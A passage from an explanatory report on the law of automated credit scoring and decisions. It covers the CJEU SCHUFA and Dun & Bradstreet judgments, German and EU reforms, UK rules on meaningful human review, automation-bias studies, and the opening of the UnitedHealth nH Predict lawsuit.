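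The ruling had a second, potentially much worse consequence for SCHUFA, because Article 22 prohibits any score that falls under it unless an exception applies. The only possible basis for an exception that the Wiesbaden court could see was section 31 of Germany's data protection act. It had serious doubts about that section, which regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

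### What a scoring agency can know about its customers

Under this ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how someone else later uses it. Nathan Genicot raised this problem a week after the judgment in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The same score could be a decision at a bank that relies on it alone but only information at a bank that weighs several factors. Yet the agency must meet some of its duties to inform people before it processes their data, when it can't know which bank will ask for the score. Employers and insurers use such scores too. Genicot suggested that one solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. He mentioned the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model because it requires American agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

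Genicot is right about the timing, but an agency has contracts with its customers and could ask them how they use its scores. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed wording that would have suited this approach. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that he wrote of a lender that draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The Court left those words out of its answer.

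A bank's reliance on credit scores can be measured by its refusal rate among low scorers who passed every other check. If the bank refuses 95 percent of them, the score is decisive. The refusal rate among all low scorers can mislead. A bank might refuse 980 of every 1,000, but many of them may also earn too little for the loan and would have been refused anyway. The bank can calculate the rate for those who passed every other check only if it records the result of each check separately.

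Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, looked at the individual case instead. On 21 October 2026 it ruled in the cases of four people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered the company to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the most important criteria. The Federal Court overturned those orders and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not established that the scores had decisively influenced anyone's decision, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026).

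Applicants have to prove that influence, but the court made this much easier. If a woman can show that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company turned her down around the same time, the court will presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA must then show that it wasn't, according to *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026). For that it would probably need the company's decision record, which might show, for example, that she had failed on income before anyone looked at the score. The court also made clear that the replies SCHUFA sent to the four in 2023 would not be enough if the four turn out to have a claim. Those replies listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in a table and referred to the internet for the rest.

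Beata Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) welcomes the presumption, which she calls the lightning-and-thunder rule, because a rejected customer can't see how the bank decided. She objects strongly to the other half of the ruling, which makes people wait until a score has led to a refusal of a loan or a flat before they can learn how SCHUFA weighs their data. A lawyer at the privacy group noyb made much the same complaint in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*. The complaint is reasonable, since people would rather find a mistake before a refusal than after it. They can at least ask for the data itself at any time, which will reveal a wrong entry but not how much it affects the score.

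### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The second judgment dealt with what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave CK indicated very good credit standing. The agency said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

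An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what she should receive, and the expert drew up a demanding list:

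- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

With that file, a specialist could have reproduced CK's score and compared it with others. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 instead gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data the agency used and how. The agency cannot refuse to explain because the system is complex. But a complex formula or a detailed description of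 every step would not be concise and intelligible enough.

Giving CK the whole algorithm would not explain the decision well enough. A modern credit model may consist of several hundred decision trees, each with dozens of branches. CK couldn't tell from a complete copy whether her address had counted against her, so she wouldn't know what to dispute. The Court tied the explanation to the right to contest automated decisions, which people can't use properly without first understanding the reasons.

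The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is clear and short but describes a calculation nobody used for the decision, a problem CK had already met. The CJEU said that if Dun & Bradstreet had given the phone operator one profile and CK another, she was entitled to see the one the operator received. The agency would also have to explain why the two results differed. It can do that for an old decision only if it has kept the model version and the inputs used.

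The Court did not have to decide whether a separate explanation method such as LIME or SHAP describes what the agency "actually applied". It also did not give CK the expert's list. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations if people could not check them. Under the judgment, CK can check that her data are correct, but comparing the explanation with the model is mainly up to a data protection authority or a court. She can check more than an American applicant can, but she still has to trust much of what she is told.

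### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both refused to give details, saying their methods were trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The weights in a scoring model could well meet this definition.

The Court accepted that such secrets deserve protection but held that the company can't decide for itself what to withhold. An agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It could let CK learn how much her address had lowered her score but withhold the weights of all the other factors. Austrian law had a general rule against access where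 it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the balance of interests depends on the case, so a legislature can't fix the result in advance.

Commentators saw this as limited progress. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no direct right to the protected information and calls disclosure to an authority a first step. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) tells companies that a good plain explanation may spare them from disclosing technical details. This gives agencies a reason to explain themselves properly, but it also means that an authority may never examine the model behind an explanation that sounds convincing. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the two results contradicted each other.

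### Counterfactual explanations

The Court suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, in which the agency tells the person the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation avoids the reference points that caused problems in the American scorecard, because it compares the applicant with the pass mark rather than with an average customer.

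In mathematical terms, let *x* be the applicant's data, *f(x)* her score and *t* the pass mark. A counterfactual is any alternative set of data *x′* that would have passed, so that *f(x′) ≥ t*. There are usually many of them, so software tends to look for the closest:

*choose the x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that f(x′) ≥ t*

Here *d* is a measure of the distance between her real data and the alternative, and someone has to choose it. The applicant in the scorecard example had 60 points and needed 95. These are some of the ways she could have made up the missing 35:

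| | Credit utilisation (max. 70) | Length of history (max. 40) | Recent inquiries (max. 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual points | 20 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Better utilisation only | 55 | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| Full marks for history, 10 more for utilisation | 30 | 40 | 25 | 95 |
| Full marks for inquiries, 30 more for utilisation | 50 | 15 | 30 | 95 |
| Some improvement in all three | 35 | 30 | 30 | 95 |

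Every row is true, and the changes in each add up to 35 points, so the total can't separate them. If the lender prefers the explanation that changes the fewest factors, it will choose utilisation only. If it uses straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), it will choose the last row, which scores about 22 against 35. If it cares about what she can do soon, it will again choose utilisation, since she can pay off a card within months.

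The best choice also depends on what she wants to do with the explanation. If she plans to apply again, she needs a change she can make, but if she thinks the lender got it wrong, she needs to know which entries mattered. For example, if she learns that she would have passed without the missed payment on her file, she may be able to prove that she paid. The right in the GDPR exists mainly for people who want to contest a decision, so explanations that help them do that deserve more attention than they would get if the aim were only to give advice. A company can also choose in its own interest. If either lower utilisation or a different neighbourhood would have changed the result, it can truthfully mention utilisation and leave out the neighbourhood.

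A regional court in Bavaria removed much of that choice. In LG Bayreuth (2025) it ordered the defendant to state what the score would have been without each item of data. Such an order makes the defendant disclose embarrassing factors as well as harmless ones, but changing one item at a time has a weakness when factors interact. In the small model, high utilisation and a short history together produced a default risk of 13 percent. Improving utilisation alone would have lowered the risk to 6 percent, and improving history alone to 5 percent. Either change would have been enough with a cut-off of 8 percent, but a cut-off of 4.5 percent would have required both, which would have brought her risk to 4 percent. A list of single changes would not have shown this. Removing an item is also not straightforward, because the model needs some value in its place.

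In the scorecard example, the lender calculated the score and set the pass mark. When a credit agency calculates the score, the bank still sets the pass mark. The agency can tell an applicant that paying off her card would have added 35 points, but it may not know whether the bank would then have accepted her. The SCHUFA judgment gave people a way to ask about the calculation, but they still need the lender to tell them whether a different score would have changed the refusal.

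### SCHUFA's new score

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can work out for themselves. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026) says the reforms respond to concerns that grew after the two judgments. The new model is a scorecard with twelve criteria, which mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists with their points:

| Criterion | Maximum points | What earns the maximum |
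|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | None |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | No inquiries |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | None |
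| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan or a short one |
| Property loan | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years, or no credit line |
| Instalment loan history | 19 | A loan properly repaid |

The maximums add up to 999. A score from 642 to 708 is "acceptable", one from 709 to 775 is "good", and anything above that is "excellent". People with an unresolved payment problem get no score.

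Anyone can now work out counterfactuals for their own score. A woman with 610 points would reach the "acceptable" class if she completed the identity check, which would raise her score to 648. She would also reach it, with 665 points, if she had a mortgage and nothing else changed. Both statements are correct, but it would be unreasonable to advise her to take out a mortgage to raise her score.

The published formula helps her only if the company that refused her used it. SCHUFA's chief executive said that consumers and companies would see exactly the same score for the first time (Vogt, 2026, *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet*). But when the score came out, only about a quarter of the firms that had bought the old industry scores were already using it, and the rest have until the end of 2028 to switch (*Neuer Schufa Score*, 2026). Journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche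 Zeitung also found other models in addition to the new score, including a separate mortgage score (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*). Still, she needs her file to name the score the company received, because she could check her points, find them excellent and then lose a contract over a different score, much as CK did.

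SCHUFA will add some of that information to the free copy of a person's data, for scores that companies request from 20 November 2026. For its older models, the copy will list the scores SCHUFA supplied over the past 12 months, the data behind them and the criteria with the most weight, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), which relays a report in Der Spiegel.

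That date comes from a new German law. Section 37a of the data protection act replaces the doubtful section 31 and requires agencies to explain the most influential criteria when a score decisively influences a company's decision. It also bans certain inputs, including age, sex, name, bank account movements and address data. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether "time at current address", worth up to 94 points, counts as address data. The ban on age may also achieve less than it seems to, because a woman who got her first credit card at 18 can't earn the full 81 points for it before she is 33.

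### The lender's duties from November 2026

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives consumers rights against the lender. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026, and Germany passed its law in May, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). If a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, demand a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

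She doesn't have to show that software decided alone, so the duty applies even if the lender describes its system as decision support. She also doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive. The duty falls on the lender, which knows the cut-off, so she can ask it directly. The lender may still be unable to explain how an outside agency calculated her score, in which case she has to ask the agency under the GDPR.

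The directive extends to small loans of up to 200 euros, interest-free credit and "buy now, pay later" offers, which consumer credit law had largely left out. An ordinary phone contract or a tenancy is not a loan, so CK would still have to rely on Article 22 and the two judgments. (The EU AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86.)

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Article 22 currently allows a company to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, so people can object that automation isn't necessary when an employee could decide instead. The new wording would remove that objection by allowing automation under this exception even when a person could make the decision. The rights to human intervention and to contest the result would remain. The change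 would clearly help a lender that refuses loans automatically, but it is less clear that it would help SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. The existing Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a new one.

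## What counts as real human review: the UK test and the experiments

In the United Kingdom, an applicant's rights also depend on whether a person took a real part in refusing her, and since 5 February 2026 the law has included a test for this. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's copy of Article 22, which, like the EU's, prohibited significant automated decisions with a few exceptions. The new provisions allow most of them if the organisation offers certain safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the provisions are not retroactive, so a refusal from 2025 still falls under the old rules.

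### Articles 22A to 22D

The new text appears in the UK GDPR, the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

- **Article 22A** contains the test. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.
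- **Article 22B** keeps some restrictions. An organisation may not automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a narrow public-interest condition. It also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of approved purposes for which organisations can skip the usual weighing of people's interests.
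- **Article 22C** lists the safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- **Article 22D** lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

If software alone refuses the woman with the 9.1 percent score, her lender owes her all four duties in Article 22C, but it owes her none of them if a loan officer took a real part in the decision. Unlike an American lender, a British one can therefore avoid these duties if its software really does only assist the loan officer.

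Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the explanation must cover the individual decision, not just describe the system in general. A loan applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must respond to a challenge within a month, or three if the case is complex, and should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points.

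The ICO also distinguishes human *intervention*, a review that the person affected requests after an automated decision, from human *involvement*, which comes before the decision takes effect. A bank that offers a good appeals process has therefore met one of its duties, but its original refusal of a loan was still automated.

### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published in draft on 31 March, gives a list that it describes as non-exhaustive. The reviewer should:

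- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The officer should do this for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some cases unchecked. This requirement also rules out the "human on the loop" arrangement, in which the lender's refusals go out at six o'clock unless an officer stops them. If nobody opened an applicant's file, the refusal was automated, even if the officer read other applicants' files carefully.

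Designing or building a system doesn't count either, because that work happens long before the system decides anything about a particular applicant. Nor does only typing in the data, because the software still makes the decision. On this reading, the managers who lowered the cut-off from 10 to 8 percent were not involved in the applicant's refusal in the sense the law requires, even though they caused it.

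In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The draft accepts this as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains, which makes the decision solely automated. The second example is clear, but the first doesn't say what the manager checked, which matters most. Checking only that the system counted five late arrivals correctly doesn't address whether to give a warning. The manager considers that question if she also asks whether the clock was wrong or the employee had permission to be late.

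The draft also narrows what counts as a decision. If a system only applies a fixed rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO says that the person made the decision. This could leave a considerable gap in protection for loan applicants. Earnest's alleged automatic rejection of applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card looks much like a fixed rule. An applicant rejected under a similar rule in Britain might lose the Article 22C safeguards because the software had not evaluated her, though equality law would still apply.

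The list covers in detail when the review takes place but sets no minimum time for it. It also omits the regulator's 2019 point that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, as reported in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). For example, a loan officer may have full authority to approve an applicant the model rejected, but if her manager asks about every such loan that goes bad and never about the good customers she turned away, she will soon stop using that authority.

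The ICO says organisations "should" keep a record of how the human was involved, but doesn't specify what to include. A lenient reader might accept a name and two timestamps, but to settle a dispute, the record would also have to show which documents the officer opened and why she agreed with the AI.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and in July the ICO's *Technology* page gave "Winter 2026" as the date for the final version. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September (*Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the report repeats the central point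 that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account, but it is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Until then, organisations have the Act, the draft guidance, and the older guidance, which the ICO will withdraw once the draft is final (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

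### What more than 30 employers were doing

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about the software they use to sort job applicants. Its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most thought they were using decision support because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

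In one of the ICO's case studies, a recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. In a contrasting example, the recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers and weighs them against other material, such as CVs, before deciding, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

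The same tool, used by the same manager, can therefore provide decision support for one candidate and make an automated decision about the next. An employer can't use a policy to classify the whole system as one or the other. It needs a record for each candidate, especially those it rejected, whose files are the least likely to contain anything.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. One person would need about 21 working weeks to read them all at five minutes each. Employers buy the software to avoid that work, and much of the time they save comes from not reading the applications they reject.

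Employers took part in the study voluntarily. Those who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the findings may make employers' practices look better than they are. The regulator also did not audit the employers, examine outcomes for candidates or publish a count behind the words "most" and "many".

The findings also cast doubt on the official statistics. Only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO notes there that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that those systems retain some human involvement, but its own study found that the label was often wrong. It also quotes a government survey of firms using AI in which 84 percent said they checked its outputs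 and 67 percent reported significant checking, though most of the recruiters would presumably have said the same.

### What reviewers do with bad advice

Even if a lender does everything in the draft and its officers open each file with the training and authority they need, the officers may accept recommendations they should reject. Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Experimenters can measure this bias because they know which advice is wrong.

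In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their review did not stop the discrimination. Those who had the fair system made less gender-biased choices, but their own preferences still affected the result. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI's advice.

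This result shouldn't be surprising, because a loan officer sees one application at a time. She can notice that an income figure is missing a digit, but if a model takes a few points off every woman's score, no single file will look wrong. She could meet every item on the ICO's list and still let the discrimination through.

Errors in individual cases can mislead even trained reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases with recommendations from a language model. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.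 The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

These doctors were "suitably trained" by any ordinary standard, and wrong advice still hurt their work. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training was useless. It also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. The trial was small and used written cases, which are easier to study than patients.

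An earlier and larger trial did measure unaided performance. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians reached the right diagnosis 73.0 percent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the researchers added explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. These explanations did very little to help clinicians spot a faulty system, which lawmakers often hope explanations will do.

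Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
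|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct. An employer that judged its reviewers on ordinary work, where the system is mostly right, would therefore think them equally good. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong.

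### When review helped

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding AI improved the result when people were better on their own, but adding people made it worse when the AI was better.

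Those experiments used older systems. As a tool improves, more of a reviewer's disagreements with it will be mistakes, which is some reason to doubt that review makes a good model more accurate on average. That concern applies less to rare, serious errors, such as an application scored with someone else's debts, which a person may recognise at once.

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did recognise errors in the risk score that helps them decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores the workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Although nobody had told them about the fault, the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed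 a supervisor's approval.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same agency in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the disparity was 9 percent. A smaller disparity doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, but this result differs from the Joint Research Centre's.

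The contrast may be partly because the Allegheny workers heard the caller's account, which the algorithm did not have, so they could form a view from separate evidence. Experience may also have helped, since they knew the job and had used the tool for some time, whereas people in the experiments used an unfamiliar system for about an hour. A loan officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less evidence to check the score against. The bank could help her catch errors by letting her see the original documents or phone the applicant, though this would take longer.

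In the first of the two Allegheny studies, the researchers could recalculate the correct scores only because the county had kept the data.

### Why an override rate proves little

According to Data Protection Report, the ICO suggested in 2019 that firms watch for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have really assessed its outputs. The second half of that test is essential. If officers at two lenders each review 1,000 recommendations and override 30, both lenders have the same agreement rate, even if only one lender's officers can show that they really assessed the recommendations.

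| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the officers caught | 20 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations they overrode by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 90 | 10 |

Both lenders have an override rate of 3 percent, but lender A's officers miss four errors out of five, while lender B's miss none. At each lender, the officers correct 20 wrong decisions and introduce 10 new ones, so review reduces the total by ten. Lender A could therefore honestly report that its officers improve its decisions, even though its customers would still suffer nine times as many mistakes as lender B's.

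In general terms, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *m* the share of correct recommendations that they override by mistake, then

*override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × m*

For lender A, *e* is 10 percent and *c* is 20 percent. For lender B, *e* is 2 percent and *c* is 100 percent. An auditor who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns, and no amount of extra data on overrides will change that. A higher override rate isn't necessarily better, because a lender could reach a 10 percent target by having its officers overturn recommendations at random.

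### How to test the reviewers

The most direct method is for the lender to plant recommendations it knows to be wrong in the officers' normal work and count how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If lender A's officers caught 10 of 50 planted errors, it could estimate their catch rate at 20 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 11 to 33 percent. If they caught 2 of 10, the range would be about 6 to 51 percent, too wide to be of much use.

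The lender can then estimate how many errors its tool makes. If its officers catch a fifth of all errors and correctly overrode 20 recommendations, there were probably about 100 errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A plausible income from another applicant's payslip is a better test than an income of minus 400, which is too easy to spot. The lender also has to withdraw the planted cases before any letter goes out.

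It is harder to decide how often to plant errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for objects in simulated baggage images. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If loan officers behave similarly, a test full of errors will make them look more alert than they usually are, and they may miss a larger share of a tool's errors when the tool makes fewer of them.

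A blind second review does not need invented cases. Another officer decides a random sample of files again, without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. The sample should come from files where the first officer accepted the recommendation. At lender A, 80 of the 970 accepted recommendations were wrong, so a careful second review of 100 would find about eight errors. At lender B it would find none. Real second reviewers will disagree with each other on some difficult cases, so the lender should give part of the sample to two of them and measure how often they disagree.

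Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect, but it can only rule out a real review, not prove that one happened. An officer who approved a 20-page file after 12 seconds didn't read it, but one who had the file open for 20 minutes may have read it or been away from her desk. Records of which pages she opened help a little.

The lender can also ask officers to record their own view before the system shows its recommendation. Suppose an officer puts the applicant's risk of default at 5 percent, sees the model's 9.1 percent and settles on 8.7. She has moved 3.7 of the 4.1 points towards the model, or about 90 percent of the way. That isn't a fault if the model was right, but if she repeatedly gives up a sound estimate for a wrong one, the record shows automation bias that an override rate could not reveal.

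This may improve decisions as well as measure them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting advice, including having them decide first. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people disliked the ones that helped most. A lender would also save less time with the software, because its officers would have to assess every file properly.

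These methods all depend on someone recognising that a single decision is wrong, so they won't reliably uncover the discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. To detect it, a lender could give different officers matched files that differ only in the applicant's sex and any resulting change in the model's output, then compare the officers' decisions.

The draft UK guidance doesn't require any of this. The ICO does ask firms to monitor how often reviewers change automated decisions after a complaint, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. This monitoring is useful, but it covers only the people who complained.

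### Ben Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks it is a mistake to rely on people to supervise government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that do so and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. By assuming that they can, he argued, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial systems. An agency can point to the official who reviews a flawed algorithm's output instead of defending the algorithm itself. That official is also easy to blame when something goes wrong, despite having had little real control.

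Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

The experiments with faulty advice support his first criticism quite well. The best counterevidence is Allegheny, where workers in a real agency noticed errors that nobody had pointed out. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and the right intentions. The ICO's list covers the first two fairly well but leaves out whether the reviewer is tired or has a bonus that depends on speed.

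In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so that others check their work. His proposal is compatible with much of what Green wants. Planted errors and blind reviews would be practical ways to carry it out.

Another argument for human review doesn't depend on catch rates. An applicant may have a good explanation for a missed payment that a scoring model can't take into account. But this mainly supports having a person listen after she complains, which Article 22C provides for. It does little to justify having an officer click through 300 refusals before anyone has objected. The rule is stricter for police and other law enforcement bodies. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), in the Data Protection Act, the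 question of meaningful involvement also arises when someone reconsiders a decision, so confirming it without real scrutiny would not be enough.

Green's second criticism is harder to answer, and the UK test makes it more pressing. A firm avoids the safeguards if its decisions have meaningful human involvement, so it has a direct financial reason to present weak review as meaningful. The regulator found that most of the recruiters it examined were doing roughly this, apparently in good faith. The criticism would be much weaker if the law required firms to show how many errors their reviewers catch before it counted their involvement as meaningful. Ministers could probably move toward such a requirement through Article 22D.

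Green distrusts individual review because it lets institutions avoid responsibility. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that Bank of England and FSB executives also questioned individual review in May 2026, and that they put the firm's overall accountability first. Their view makes sense for systems that produce more output than anyone could read. But a British bank that acted on it and stopped reviewing individual loan refusals would be making solely automated decisions. It would then owe every refused applicant an explanation and, if the applicant asked, a review by a person with the power to change the result.

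## Health insurance denials: the nH Predict lawsuit

The UK test is whether a person took a real part in a decision. A federal court in Minnesota has to answer a similar question about UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, because the company promised its customers in writing that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care.

The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people. After a hospital stay, many of these patients move to a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers their care there only while they need daily skilled nursing or therapy that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. The insurer decides when a patient no longer meets these conditions, and a patient who stays longer has to pay.

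### What nH Predict does

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). According to UnitedHealth's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool's report estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy she will need, how much function she will regain and how likely she is to return to hospital. It also covers the help she will need afterwards and where similar patients went next.

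Such an estimate describes a group. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days because half of all similar patients were ready to leave by day 17. Although the prediction is accurate, an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off the half who needed longer. The accuracy of nH Predict therefore matters less than how staff use the number.

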